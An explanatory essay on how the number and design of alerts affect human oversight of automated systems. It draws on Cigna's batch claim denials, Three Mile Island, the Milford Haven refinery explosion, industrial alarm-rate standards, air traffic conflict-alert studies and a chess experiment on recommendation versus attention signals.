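# How information volume and alert design affect human control over automated decisions

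## Control, alerts and the argument for more information

In human oversight of automation, a machine makes or proposes decisions and a person, the operator, monitors, approves or stops them. Operators work in nuclear control rooms, air traffic control, hospitals and insurance offices, and more recently in software development, where AI agents write and run code on a programmer's behalf. Organisations that want to strengthen the operator's control usually add information, in the form of alerts (signals that something needs the operator's attention or action), evidence behind each decision and context around it. The added information sometimes makes operators better at catching errors and sometimes worse.

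Medical directors, the doctors whom the American health insurer Cigna employs to review claims, held such a role in 2022. According to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum and described in 2023, an algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for a given diagnosis, and queued the mismatches for denial. The doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 cases took ten seconds. Over two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and one director denied about 60,000 in a single month. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test that an outside reviewer later found medically necessary. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it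 had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. A federal judge let part of a lawsuit go ahead in 2025, as Courthouse News reported, and the plaintiffs now want to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### What control consists of

Control, for an operator, is the ability to notice a wrong automated decision and change it in time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, split this ability (they call it effective oversight) into four conditions, and an operator has to meet all of them:

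1. *Causal power.* The operator can actually change the outcome. A stop button on a factory robot gives this power. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace where nobody acts on the operator's objections.
2. *Epistemic access.* The operator knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and which action would prevent it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
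3. *Self-control.* The operator can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which takes sustained attention. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars where almost nothing happens may lose this simply because the job is dull.
4. *Fitting intentions.* The operator wants to reduce the risk. A bored employee may not, and neither may one whose other duties pull the opposite way.

Cigna's doctors had causal power at least on paper, since many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the former employees are right about the records, the doctors had little epistemic access. Their self-control was also doubtful, because 1.2 seconds a case is hardly enough time to decide anything about an individual patient. The company also sent each director a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases, which gave them no incentive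 to spend longer on an uncertain one. Showing the complete patient file on the screen beside every claim would, in principle, have given the doctors epistemic access, but it would not have changed the pace or the scorecard.

Sterz and colleagues chart how they expect sixteen factors to affect the four conditions, though they say much of this still needs testing. Three of the factors concern information: making a system's workings understandable, presenting its inputs and outputs in readable form, and preselecting which outputs the operator should review. All three would improve only epistemic access, and preselection would do so by showing the operator fewer outputs. The other conditions depend on things like intervention options, training, motivation, rest and job design.

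Even epistemic access requires more than information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant cue is available, the operator detects it, and the operator interprets it correctly. More information directly ensures only that the cue is available, and may well make it harder to detect if it is now one of five hundred on the screen.

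### Three ways in which oversight fails

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts as the alerts become more numerous or repetitive. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, trace it to a mismatch between detection rules designed to miss as little as possible and analysts' limited capacity to review alerts. They propose measuring it by the share of alerts left undecided, how often analysts mistake harmless events for attacks, and how much accuracy falls over a shift. Overloaded analysts resort to shortcuts, such as suppressing whole classes of alert or trusting a tool's severity score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same problem among people who supervise AI agents, calling it "oversight saturation", and warns that it can be under way long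 before a failure reveals it.

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence justifies. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both. Compared with no decision support, correct support cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. So when an alert system works most of the time, people start to treat a screen without alerts as an all-clear.

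Diffusion of accountability occurs when responsibility is spread over so many people and systems that nobody effectively answers for the result. Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk while documenting the oversight of a hiring system, where the roles of the two designated overseers turned out to need clearer definition. Blame can also fall on one person who lacks the authority or information to prevent a failure. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term in discussing a reviewer of three hundred proposals a day.

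### The argument for more information

The case for giving operators more runs roughly as follows.

1. Operators can correct only the errors that they notice.
2. More alerts mean that operators notice more errors.
3. More evidence and context mean better judgement of each decision.
4. Others can hold a fully informed person responsible, and so that person takes care.

Therefore more information gives more control.

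People hold this view, though they seldom state all of it at once. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines two guards for an AI coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred, and expects most people to call the second safer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a common policy assumption that transparency, explainability and human review together largely solve the accountability problem. Both writers reject the view they report. But it is a reasonable starting point, and the prescribing experiment supports part of it, since correct alerts there prevented more than half of the errors.

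Operators can correct only what they notice, which is almost true by definition. They also need a working way to intervene, such as a stop button. The claims about alerts and evidence are empirical, and they share a weakness, which is that they treat each alert or page of context in isolation. Operators work through a queue, where time spent on one item is not available for the next.

Information alone also doesn't make a person morally responsible for an outcome. According to Sterz and colleagues, responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and information supplies at most epistemic access. Even a fully responsible person may be careless, because having fitting intentions is a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues expect that feeling a duty to explain themselves will often make operators more attentive. But they warn that an operator who must file a report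 after every override (here, a rejection of the system's decision) may let a doubtful output stand because accepting it requires no explanation. In hospital prescribing, by contrast, "override" means dismissing an alert and carrying on.

### Rare errors and limited time

More alerts can lead to fewer corrections. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad, and the operator has time to check 100 alerts properly. The designers can choose between two alerts. Alert A flags 90% of the bad decisions and 5% of the good ones, while Alert B flags 70% of the bad decisions but only 0.5% of the good ones. A flagged good decision is a false alarm. A bad decision that raises no alert, or that the operator lets through, is a miss. Precision is the share of alerts that flag a bad decision.

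| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions flagged, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Good decisions flagged, of 9,990 | about 500 | about 50 |
| Alerts a day | about 509 | about 57 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Bad decisions caught with 100 checks | about 2 | 7 |

With alert A, the operator checks about a fifth of the queue and, if the alerts come in random order, can expect to find about 1.8 of the nine real problems. With alert B, the operator clears the whole queue, catches all seven flagged problems and has time left over. Alert A catches more only if the operator can check about 400 alerts a day. Finding all nine problems takes 509 checks, which is nine times the work B requires to find seven.

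Whenever the queue exceeds what the operator can check, the expected catch is the operator's capacity multiplied by the alert's precision. Improving A until it flags every bad decision raises the catch from 1.8 to 2.0, while halving its rate of false alarms without changing its detection rate raises the catch to 3.5. Alert B leaves three bad decisions unflagged. Alert A leaves only one unflagged, but the operator never opens about seven of the others it flags. An inquiry would therefore find nine alerts for bad decisions on file, of which the operator had opened about two.

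*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network with a million log records a day, two break-ins that each touch ten records, and a single security officer. Harmless records outnumber the others so heavily that precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

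The worked example makes three assumptions, not all of which favour alert B. One is that capacity is fixed at 100 checks. Real operators who face 509 alerts may well hurry, reading more of them but less carefully.

Another assumption is that nothing ranks the alerts. If a reliable ranking placed all nine of A's real problems among the first hundred alerts, the operator would catch all nine, and A would beat B. Much of the work that Ndichu and colleagues review tries to do something similar by filtering alerts, ordering them or grouping those that belong to one incident. This research is probably the best defence of the claim that more alerts mean more errors noticed, although only a small part of it comes from working security centres.

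The example also assumes that the hundredth alert gets the same care as the first, which makes A look better than it would be in practice. Axelsson expected low precision to teach the security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there was time to investigate every one. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up, and found that the safest policy refers fewer actions to the human than it could. That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it cannot show how fast real people do. Researchers could measure the decline using the permission prompts of AI coding agents, which ask the user to approve one action before it runs.

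Real queues can be far longer than 509 alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the nine-member security team of an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The alerts came in at 24,000 to 134,000 a day, though from 2020 a router dealt with some of them automatically. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Nearly half were what security analysts call benign triggers, which are false alarms to the person reading the queue even though the rule fired correctly on something the organisation had a good reason to allow.

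This was a single site with an unusually open network, and other centres may differ. But the same records also suggest that cutting alerts is not enough. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. A shorter or better-sorted queue would not have helped the team with those four, because the evidence had to come from somewhere other than the network monitor.

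## Too many alarms and one missing reading: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, had far more alarms than they could use but no direct reading of a valve through which the reactor was losing cooling water. Part of the core melted. The missing reading probably explains more of the accident than the alarms do, although people often cite it as an example of alarm overload.

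In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If the pressure falls too far, the reactor's own water boils and no longer cools the fuel properly. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, regulates the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close when it drops. No instrument at Three Mile Island measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer.

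### The first hours

The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m., with the plant at 97% power. Two seconds later the turbine shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor system rose, the relief valve opened, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. The shutdown had been ordinary so far, but the fuel still needed cooling because it was producing about 6% as much heat as before.

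The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, likewise says that the crew's instruments indicated a closed valve while cooling water escaped as steam.

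The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its total, through the valve and a drainage line. A backup valve could have stopped the leak. If the operators had known to close it early, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience.

Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room when the first alarm sounded. Their shift supervisor, William Zewe, was in an office behind them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Faust said later, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant alarms, and some key indicators were in places where the operators could not see them. The computer also printed a log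 of alarms, but the printer fell so far behind events that the log was little use for working out what was happening.

Meanwhile the emergency pumps for the steam generators had started, and an operator noted this 14 seconds into the accident. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve on each line was closed, so no water could get through. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light. Nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before someone spotted the problem and Faust opened the valves.

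The most harmful decision came in between. About two minutes into the accident, the reactor pressure dropped sharply and two large emergency pumps automatically began to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had been trained to keep the system from filling completely, because that makes pressure harder to control and may damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, Frederick therefore overrode the automatic response, which had been correct, by shutting one pump down and cutting the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Within about a minute, steam bubbles were forming in the reactor system. They pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further even as the reactor ran short of water.

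More evidence of a leak arrived over the next two hours.

| Time | Evidence | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | Zewe put it down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the pit under the reactor building | Frederick later advised stopping the pit's pumps, since he did not know where the water came from |
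| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | Nobody recognised this as a sign of steam |
| Shortly after 5:00 | All four main cooling pumps shook violently | The crew feared damage and had shut off all four by 5:41 |

The crew closed the backup valve at 6:22. Testimony conflicts on whose idea it was, and Frederick said at one point that they had run out of other things to try. They took almost another hour to turn the emergency pumps fully back on, and nobody has explained why. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

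### Would fewer alarms have helped?

The President's Commission thought the fundamental causes of the accident included poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It thought other investigations missed these causes by blaming operator error, though it agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The Commission also pointed to a warning written thirteen months earlier by an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor. He wrote that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling in similar circumstances. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

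The control room had two faults that people tend to confuse. There were too many alarms with nothing to rank them, and some information was missing. No instrument directly showed the valve's position, and no display showed that the cooling water was turning into steam. The crew had to infer that from the pressure and temperature readings, which were both on display.

If the control room had suppressed all but the ten most important alarms, the operators would have had more time to think and might have found the closed feedwater valves sooner. Those valves had no significant effect on the outcome, although the search for an explanation added to the confusion. The operators would probably still have cut the emergency cooling. Frederick decided to do so about four and a half minutes into the accident because the water level, which he was watching closely, was rising. The alarm for water in the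 pit, a much clearer sign of a leak, did not sound until about six minutes later.

Staff also noticed some of the later evidence despite the alarms. Zewe knew that the drain pipe was hot. Frederick heard about the water in the pit by telephone and checked the figure on the computer. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, saw at once that a high water level combined with low pressure was very unusual. In Gaube and colleagues' terms for monitoring, these cues were available and staff detected them, but did not interpret them correctly. A shorter list of alarms mostly helps with detection. It might also have helped with interpretation by leaving staff less harried, but that is much more speculative.

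A direct reading of the valve's position looks like a stronger remedy, because the crew's other evidence about the valve was poor. One emergency procedure treated a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and Zewe had seen readings of about 198°F, and sometimes just over 200°F, in normal running, so the plant routinely operated above the 130°F threshold. The temperature was therefore an imprecise signal of an open valve, and the crew had good reason to discount it. A reading of 285°F should have worried them anyway, though Zewe remembered it as about 230°F. A sensor on the valve itself could have distinguished a slight leak from a valve stuck open.

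After the accident, American regulators required plants to give operators more information by installing direct indications of relief-valve position and instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling. The President's Commission unanimously judged that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. Operators who had read the warning from Babcock & Wilcox would have had a reason, before any alarm sounded, to leave the pumps running whatever the water level appeared to show.

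### The Milford Haven explosion

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows the danger of too many alarms more clearly. An electrical storm that morning disrupted several of the refinery's processes. Staff kept one unit running for hours when they should have shut it down. Liquid trapped behind a closed valve eventually backed up into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The blast injured 26 people and killed nobody.

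In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, while also running the plant. Even if they had divided the alarms evenly and done nothing else, they would have had only 4.8 seconds for each one. That is enough time to press a button to acknowledge an alarm and perhaps read its label, but not to work out its cause, especially when the cause is a valve several steps upstream of the equipment raising the alarms.

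HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, whereas at Three Mile Island a valve was open when it appeared to be shut. The displays did not give the operators an overview of the process, which could have let them compare the flow into a vessel with the flow out. Poor maintenance and an unassessed modification to the plant also contributed.

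IChemE, the British-based professional body for chemical engineers, recommends limiting alarms to a number that the operator can effectively monitor, with a documented response for each. For a refinery, this would mean removing a great many alarms. IChemE also recommends a critical high-level alarm on the drum that catches liquid on its way to the flare, so that someone or something starts removing the liquid quickly.

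I think fewer alarms would have helped more here than at Three Mile Island, because the trouble built up over hours and the operators had repeated chances to stop the unit.

 

### Alarm-rate standards

Milford Haven helped to prompt the best-known guidance on industrial alarms, EEMUA 191, which a British association of equipment users first published in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, in 2014. All three define an alarm narrowly, as a signal that tells the operator about an abnormal condition requiring a timely response. A signal that the operator doesn't need to act on should not be an alarm, though it may belong in a log or on a status display.

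Engineers apply this rule by reviewing a plant's alarms one at a time. For each, they write down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. An entry for Three Mile Island might have read "relief valve still open although pressure has fallen below the closing point; close the backup valve." Writing that entry would also have revealed that the plant lacked a sensor for the valve's position, which the alarm needs to work.

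An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequences are and how quickly the operator must act. The usual target is about 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low. If most alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps operators decide which to handle first.

In steady running, EEMUA 191 regards an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the first ten minutes after a major upset it gives separate bands:

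| Alarms in ten minutes | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Manageable, unless several alarms need complicated responses |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably abandon the alarm system |

Three Mile Island and Milford Haven both fall in the worst band, and Faust's wish to throw away the panel is close to the reaction predicted for that band. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, lasting until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods need a separate measure because averages hide bursts. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day, and a plant could meet that average even if 120 of them came in a single ten-minute period.

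Alarm suppression can reduce bursts of alarms that share a cause. When a pump stops, flow and pressure fall downstream, and each drop may set off its own alarm. The control system can hide those alarms and show the operator only the pump alarm. The Kemeny Commission found roughly this capability missing at Three Mile Island, but suppression depends on the software identifying the cause correctly. Software that relied on the signal sent to close the relief valve would have treated the valve as shut, and might have hidden evidence that it was open.

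Many plants have missed the targets by a wide margin. *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design* (Izadi and colleagues, 2009) gave industry averages of about six alarms every ten minutes in oil and gas, eight in power generation and nine in petrochemicals. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 in ten minutes. Some plants have surely improved since then.

There is much less evidence that meeting the targets makes a plant safer. The thresholds are based largely on the experience of engineers and operators. Companies can easily count the alarms they remove, but serious accidents are too rare for one plant to compare the years before and after. The case for the standards therefore relies mostly on accident investigations and on calculations of how many alarms operators can check. These are good reasons to avoid 275 alarms in 11 minutes, but they don't show that one alarm every ten minutes is much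 better than two. Hospitals can offer more direct evidence because they have changed alarm thresholds and measured the results.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered a more general explanation of why operators struggle in such moments. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

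People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research which suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators also find it difficult to take over from the automation, because skills and knowledge fade without use and they rarely control the process by hand. Better automation gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

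Her point about practice fits Three Mile Island well. The crew said they had never met this combination of events, at the plant or in a simulator, and the Kemeny Commission thought their training might have been adequate for normal operation. They had learned not to overfill the system, and they applied that rule when it was wrong.

The point about vigilance does not fit this accident well, because Frederick and Faust were alert and responded within seconds. They also had no bad automated decision to override, since the automatic emergency pumps were doing what was needed until Frederick cut them back. Better practice might have made him doubt the water level reading, but it would not have shown him that the relief valve was open, and the panel was misleading about the valve even to a skilled operator.

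## False alarms in air traffic control

People who hear repeated false alarms can learn that an alarm probably means nothing, and then respond late or not at all to a real one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Researchers who looked for it among working American air traffic controllers found no clear sign of it, even though around half of the automatic warnings in air traffic control that two aircraft are getting too close turn out to be false.

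The laboratory evidence for the effect is good. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it. They reacted to the next warning with less fear. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured behaviour, interrupting participants during a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, a habit known as probability matching. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

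Probability matching is a poor strategy. If an alarm is right 75% of the time, a person who answers three quarters of the alarms without being able to tell which are real will miss a quarter of the real problems that set it off and make the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who answered every alarm would be right 75% of the time and miss none of those problems. This calculation applies only when the person has no information besides the alarm, which is rarely true of a controller.

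### Conflict alerts at five American centres

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. They normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Software projects the aircraft's tracks a short way ahead and shows a conflict alert on the radar screen if two aircraft seem about to get closer than that.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts and expected to find a cry-wolf effect, which accident investigators had partly blamed for some collisions. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. A conference paper on the same project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and reports slightly different figures, with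 497 alerts, 47% of them false.

The researchers used recorded radar tracks to determine, for each alert, whether the danger was real, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took and whether the two aircraft lost separation. If controllers had learned to distrust the alerts, those at the centres with the most false alerts should have ignored more of the true ones or responded to them later.

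Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but a false alert doesn't require them to turn an aircraft. A controller who acted on every true alert and no false ones would leave 28% unanswered at the centre with the lowest share of false alerts and 58% at the centre with the highest. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers responded more slowly. The centres with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation either.

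This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. The sample included only about 270 true alerts, and the five facilities differ in other ways that are hard to separate from their false-alarm rates. Radar tracks also show only what the aircraft did, not what the controller noticed.

False alerts are much more common in some other airspace. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), a system covering West African upper airspace produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. A cry-wolf effect seems more likely there, but two true alerts are too few to show how controllers respond to real ones.

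*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that in the United States, 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The estimates were based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they cannot show whether controllers were wrong to ignore an alert. If controllers had begun to disregard true alerts, this method might have counted some of those as nuisances.

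Frequent false alarms can also do harm by leading officials to restrict a warning system, even if no controller ignores an alert. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had restricted the low-altitude warning system there because of frequent nuisance alerts, and the controller therefore received no warning. American accident investigators listed the restriction among the contributing causes.

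### Why the controllers kept responding

A controller can check a conflict alert against the radar picture, which shows both aircraft with their heights and speeds. Checking an alert is worthwhile when its precision, multiplied by the harm a response would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of the check. A glance takes a second or two and a mid-air collision may kill hundreds of people, so even a precision of 1% would justify looking. Axelsson's security officer had to search log records to check an alarm, which makes ignoring it much more tempting. Prescribers, among whom alert fatigue is common, may have to reread a patient's notes to check an alert.

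Wickens and colleagues found that controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. Their job is to look for conflicts all day, with or without the software. An alert about a problem the controller has already dealt with can be annoying, but it does little to change what they believe about the two aircraft.

Many of the false alerts also involved aircraft that came close to the minimum separation. If two aircraft pass 5.5 miles apart where the minimum is five, the alert is false, but the controller probably wanted to watch them anyway, so it damages trust less than a fire alarm set off by cooking.

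Anticipation is probably the most important of these explanations, and it limits how far the result applies. These controllers were doing the work themselves, with the alert as a backup, so they kept getting the practice that Bainbridge thought operators lose when automation takes over. A person who reviews an automated system's decisions only when an alert appears has no comparable picture of the situation, and the field study gives little reason to expect the same result for them.

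### Compliance and reliance

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separated trust in an alert into two parts. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. A driver complies by braking at a collision warning, and relies on the system by looking away from the road because no warning is sounding.

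In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. False alarms lower the first share and misses lower the second, so a rational user of a system with many false alarms and no misses would doubt its alerts but trust its silence completely.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to add two scales and compare the total with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. Some students had no help. Others had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure, and this aid was either perfect or wrong in 40% of trials. The experimenters told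 students with an imperfect aid which kind of error to expect. Each student completed 80 trials, half with a failure.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 40 trials with a failure | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Alerts in 40 normal trials | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Precision | n/a | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silent trials with nothing wrong | n/a | 100% | 100% | 56% |
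| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge closely and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but their joystick work seems to have suffered. When the aid alerted them, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect aid.

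False alarms harmed performance more. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they still wrongly reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse than students with a perfect aid while the alert was silent. The worse steering is surprising, because silence from their aid always meant that nothing was wrong. They evidently kept checking the gauge when they could have waited for an alert.

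Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may be distracting, or that students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. Another possibility is that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the whole system is bad, without judging its alerts and its silences separately. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it had only about eight people in each group.

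Its results also don't hold everywhere. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less with a traffic alert when it became more prone to false alarms, but they did better at their simulated flying. Perhaps they had learned to ignore the alert and concentrate on flying, which would be a gain only if the alerts they ignored didn't matter.

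Precision was 56% for the students' false-alarm-prone aid and about 55% for the conflict alerts in the American field study. Yet false alarms badly slowed the students and had no visible effect on the controllers, so precision alone cannot explain the cry-wolf effect. The students had ten minutes of practice and a gauge that required mental arithmetic, while the controllers were trained professionals who usually had a picture they could read quickly.

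When a conflict's geometry was hard to visualise from the radar screen, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied on the alerts more but complied with them less. Controllers tended to wait for the alert and then were less inclined to act on it. One explanation is that they could no longer assess the conflict at a glance, which made their situation more like that of the students with the awkward gauge. The researchers saw no need to change the alert software substantially in general, but they suggested modifying the system to help with these conflicts.

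### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from about 20 earlier studies to estimate how reliable an aid such as an alert must be to help people. They put the break-even point at roughly 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

A bad aid can do harm because people keep depending on it when they could ignore it, especially when they are busy. A spoken alert is also hard to shut out. The gauge experiment fits the estimate reasonably well. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid monitored the gauge clearly worse than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did about as well as students with no aid.

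The threshold is much less useful outside the laboratory, because reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct silences. Failures are common in many experiments, but where they are rare, almost any alert looks reliable. An alert that never sounded would score 99.9%, and Alert A in the earlier worked example would score 95% despite its precision of 1.8%, because it correctly stayed silent on nearly 9,500 good decisions.

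The 70% figure does not work as a threshold for precision either, because American conflict alerts would fall below it and controllers seemed to cope with them. Any real break-even point must also depend on how well people do the task unaided. The students without an aid already read the gauge well, so even a perfect aid could have improved their accuracy only slightly. An equally unreliable alert might be useful in a task that people do badly, such as spotting one tampered file among thousands. The figure is therefore best read as a warning that mediocre aids can do harm, not as a standard for approving alerts.

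### "Look here" and "do this"

A conflict alert directs the controller's attention to two aircraft without suggesting a solution. Other alerts also recommend a solution. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The participants played full games. In some games, software showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as important, and in the rest they had no help.

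Players did better with either signal than with no help. Those who saw the best move did better on that move than those who received only the attention signal, which told them that the moment mattered, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players who received only the attention signal slowed down at the critical moment and also played better afterwards.

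Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, one participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The recommended move may also have been too difficult to follow up. A chess program chooses the move that leads to the best result if the program itself plays the rest of the game. Suppose a sacrifice forces a win, but only if the player finds ten exact moves, while a quiet exchange keeps a modest advantage. A club player might win 40% of games after the sacrifice and 60% after the exchange, so the exchange would be the better recommendation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues address this problem in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The standard method adds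 a move's immediate reward to the value of the position it leads to, and they propose judging that position by how the human is likely to play it. If they are right, recommending moves that are easier to follow up should remove some of the decline, but players would stop thinking after those moves too if laziness is the main cause.

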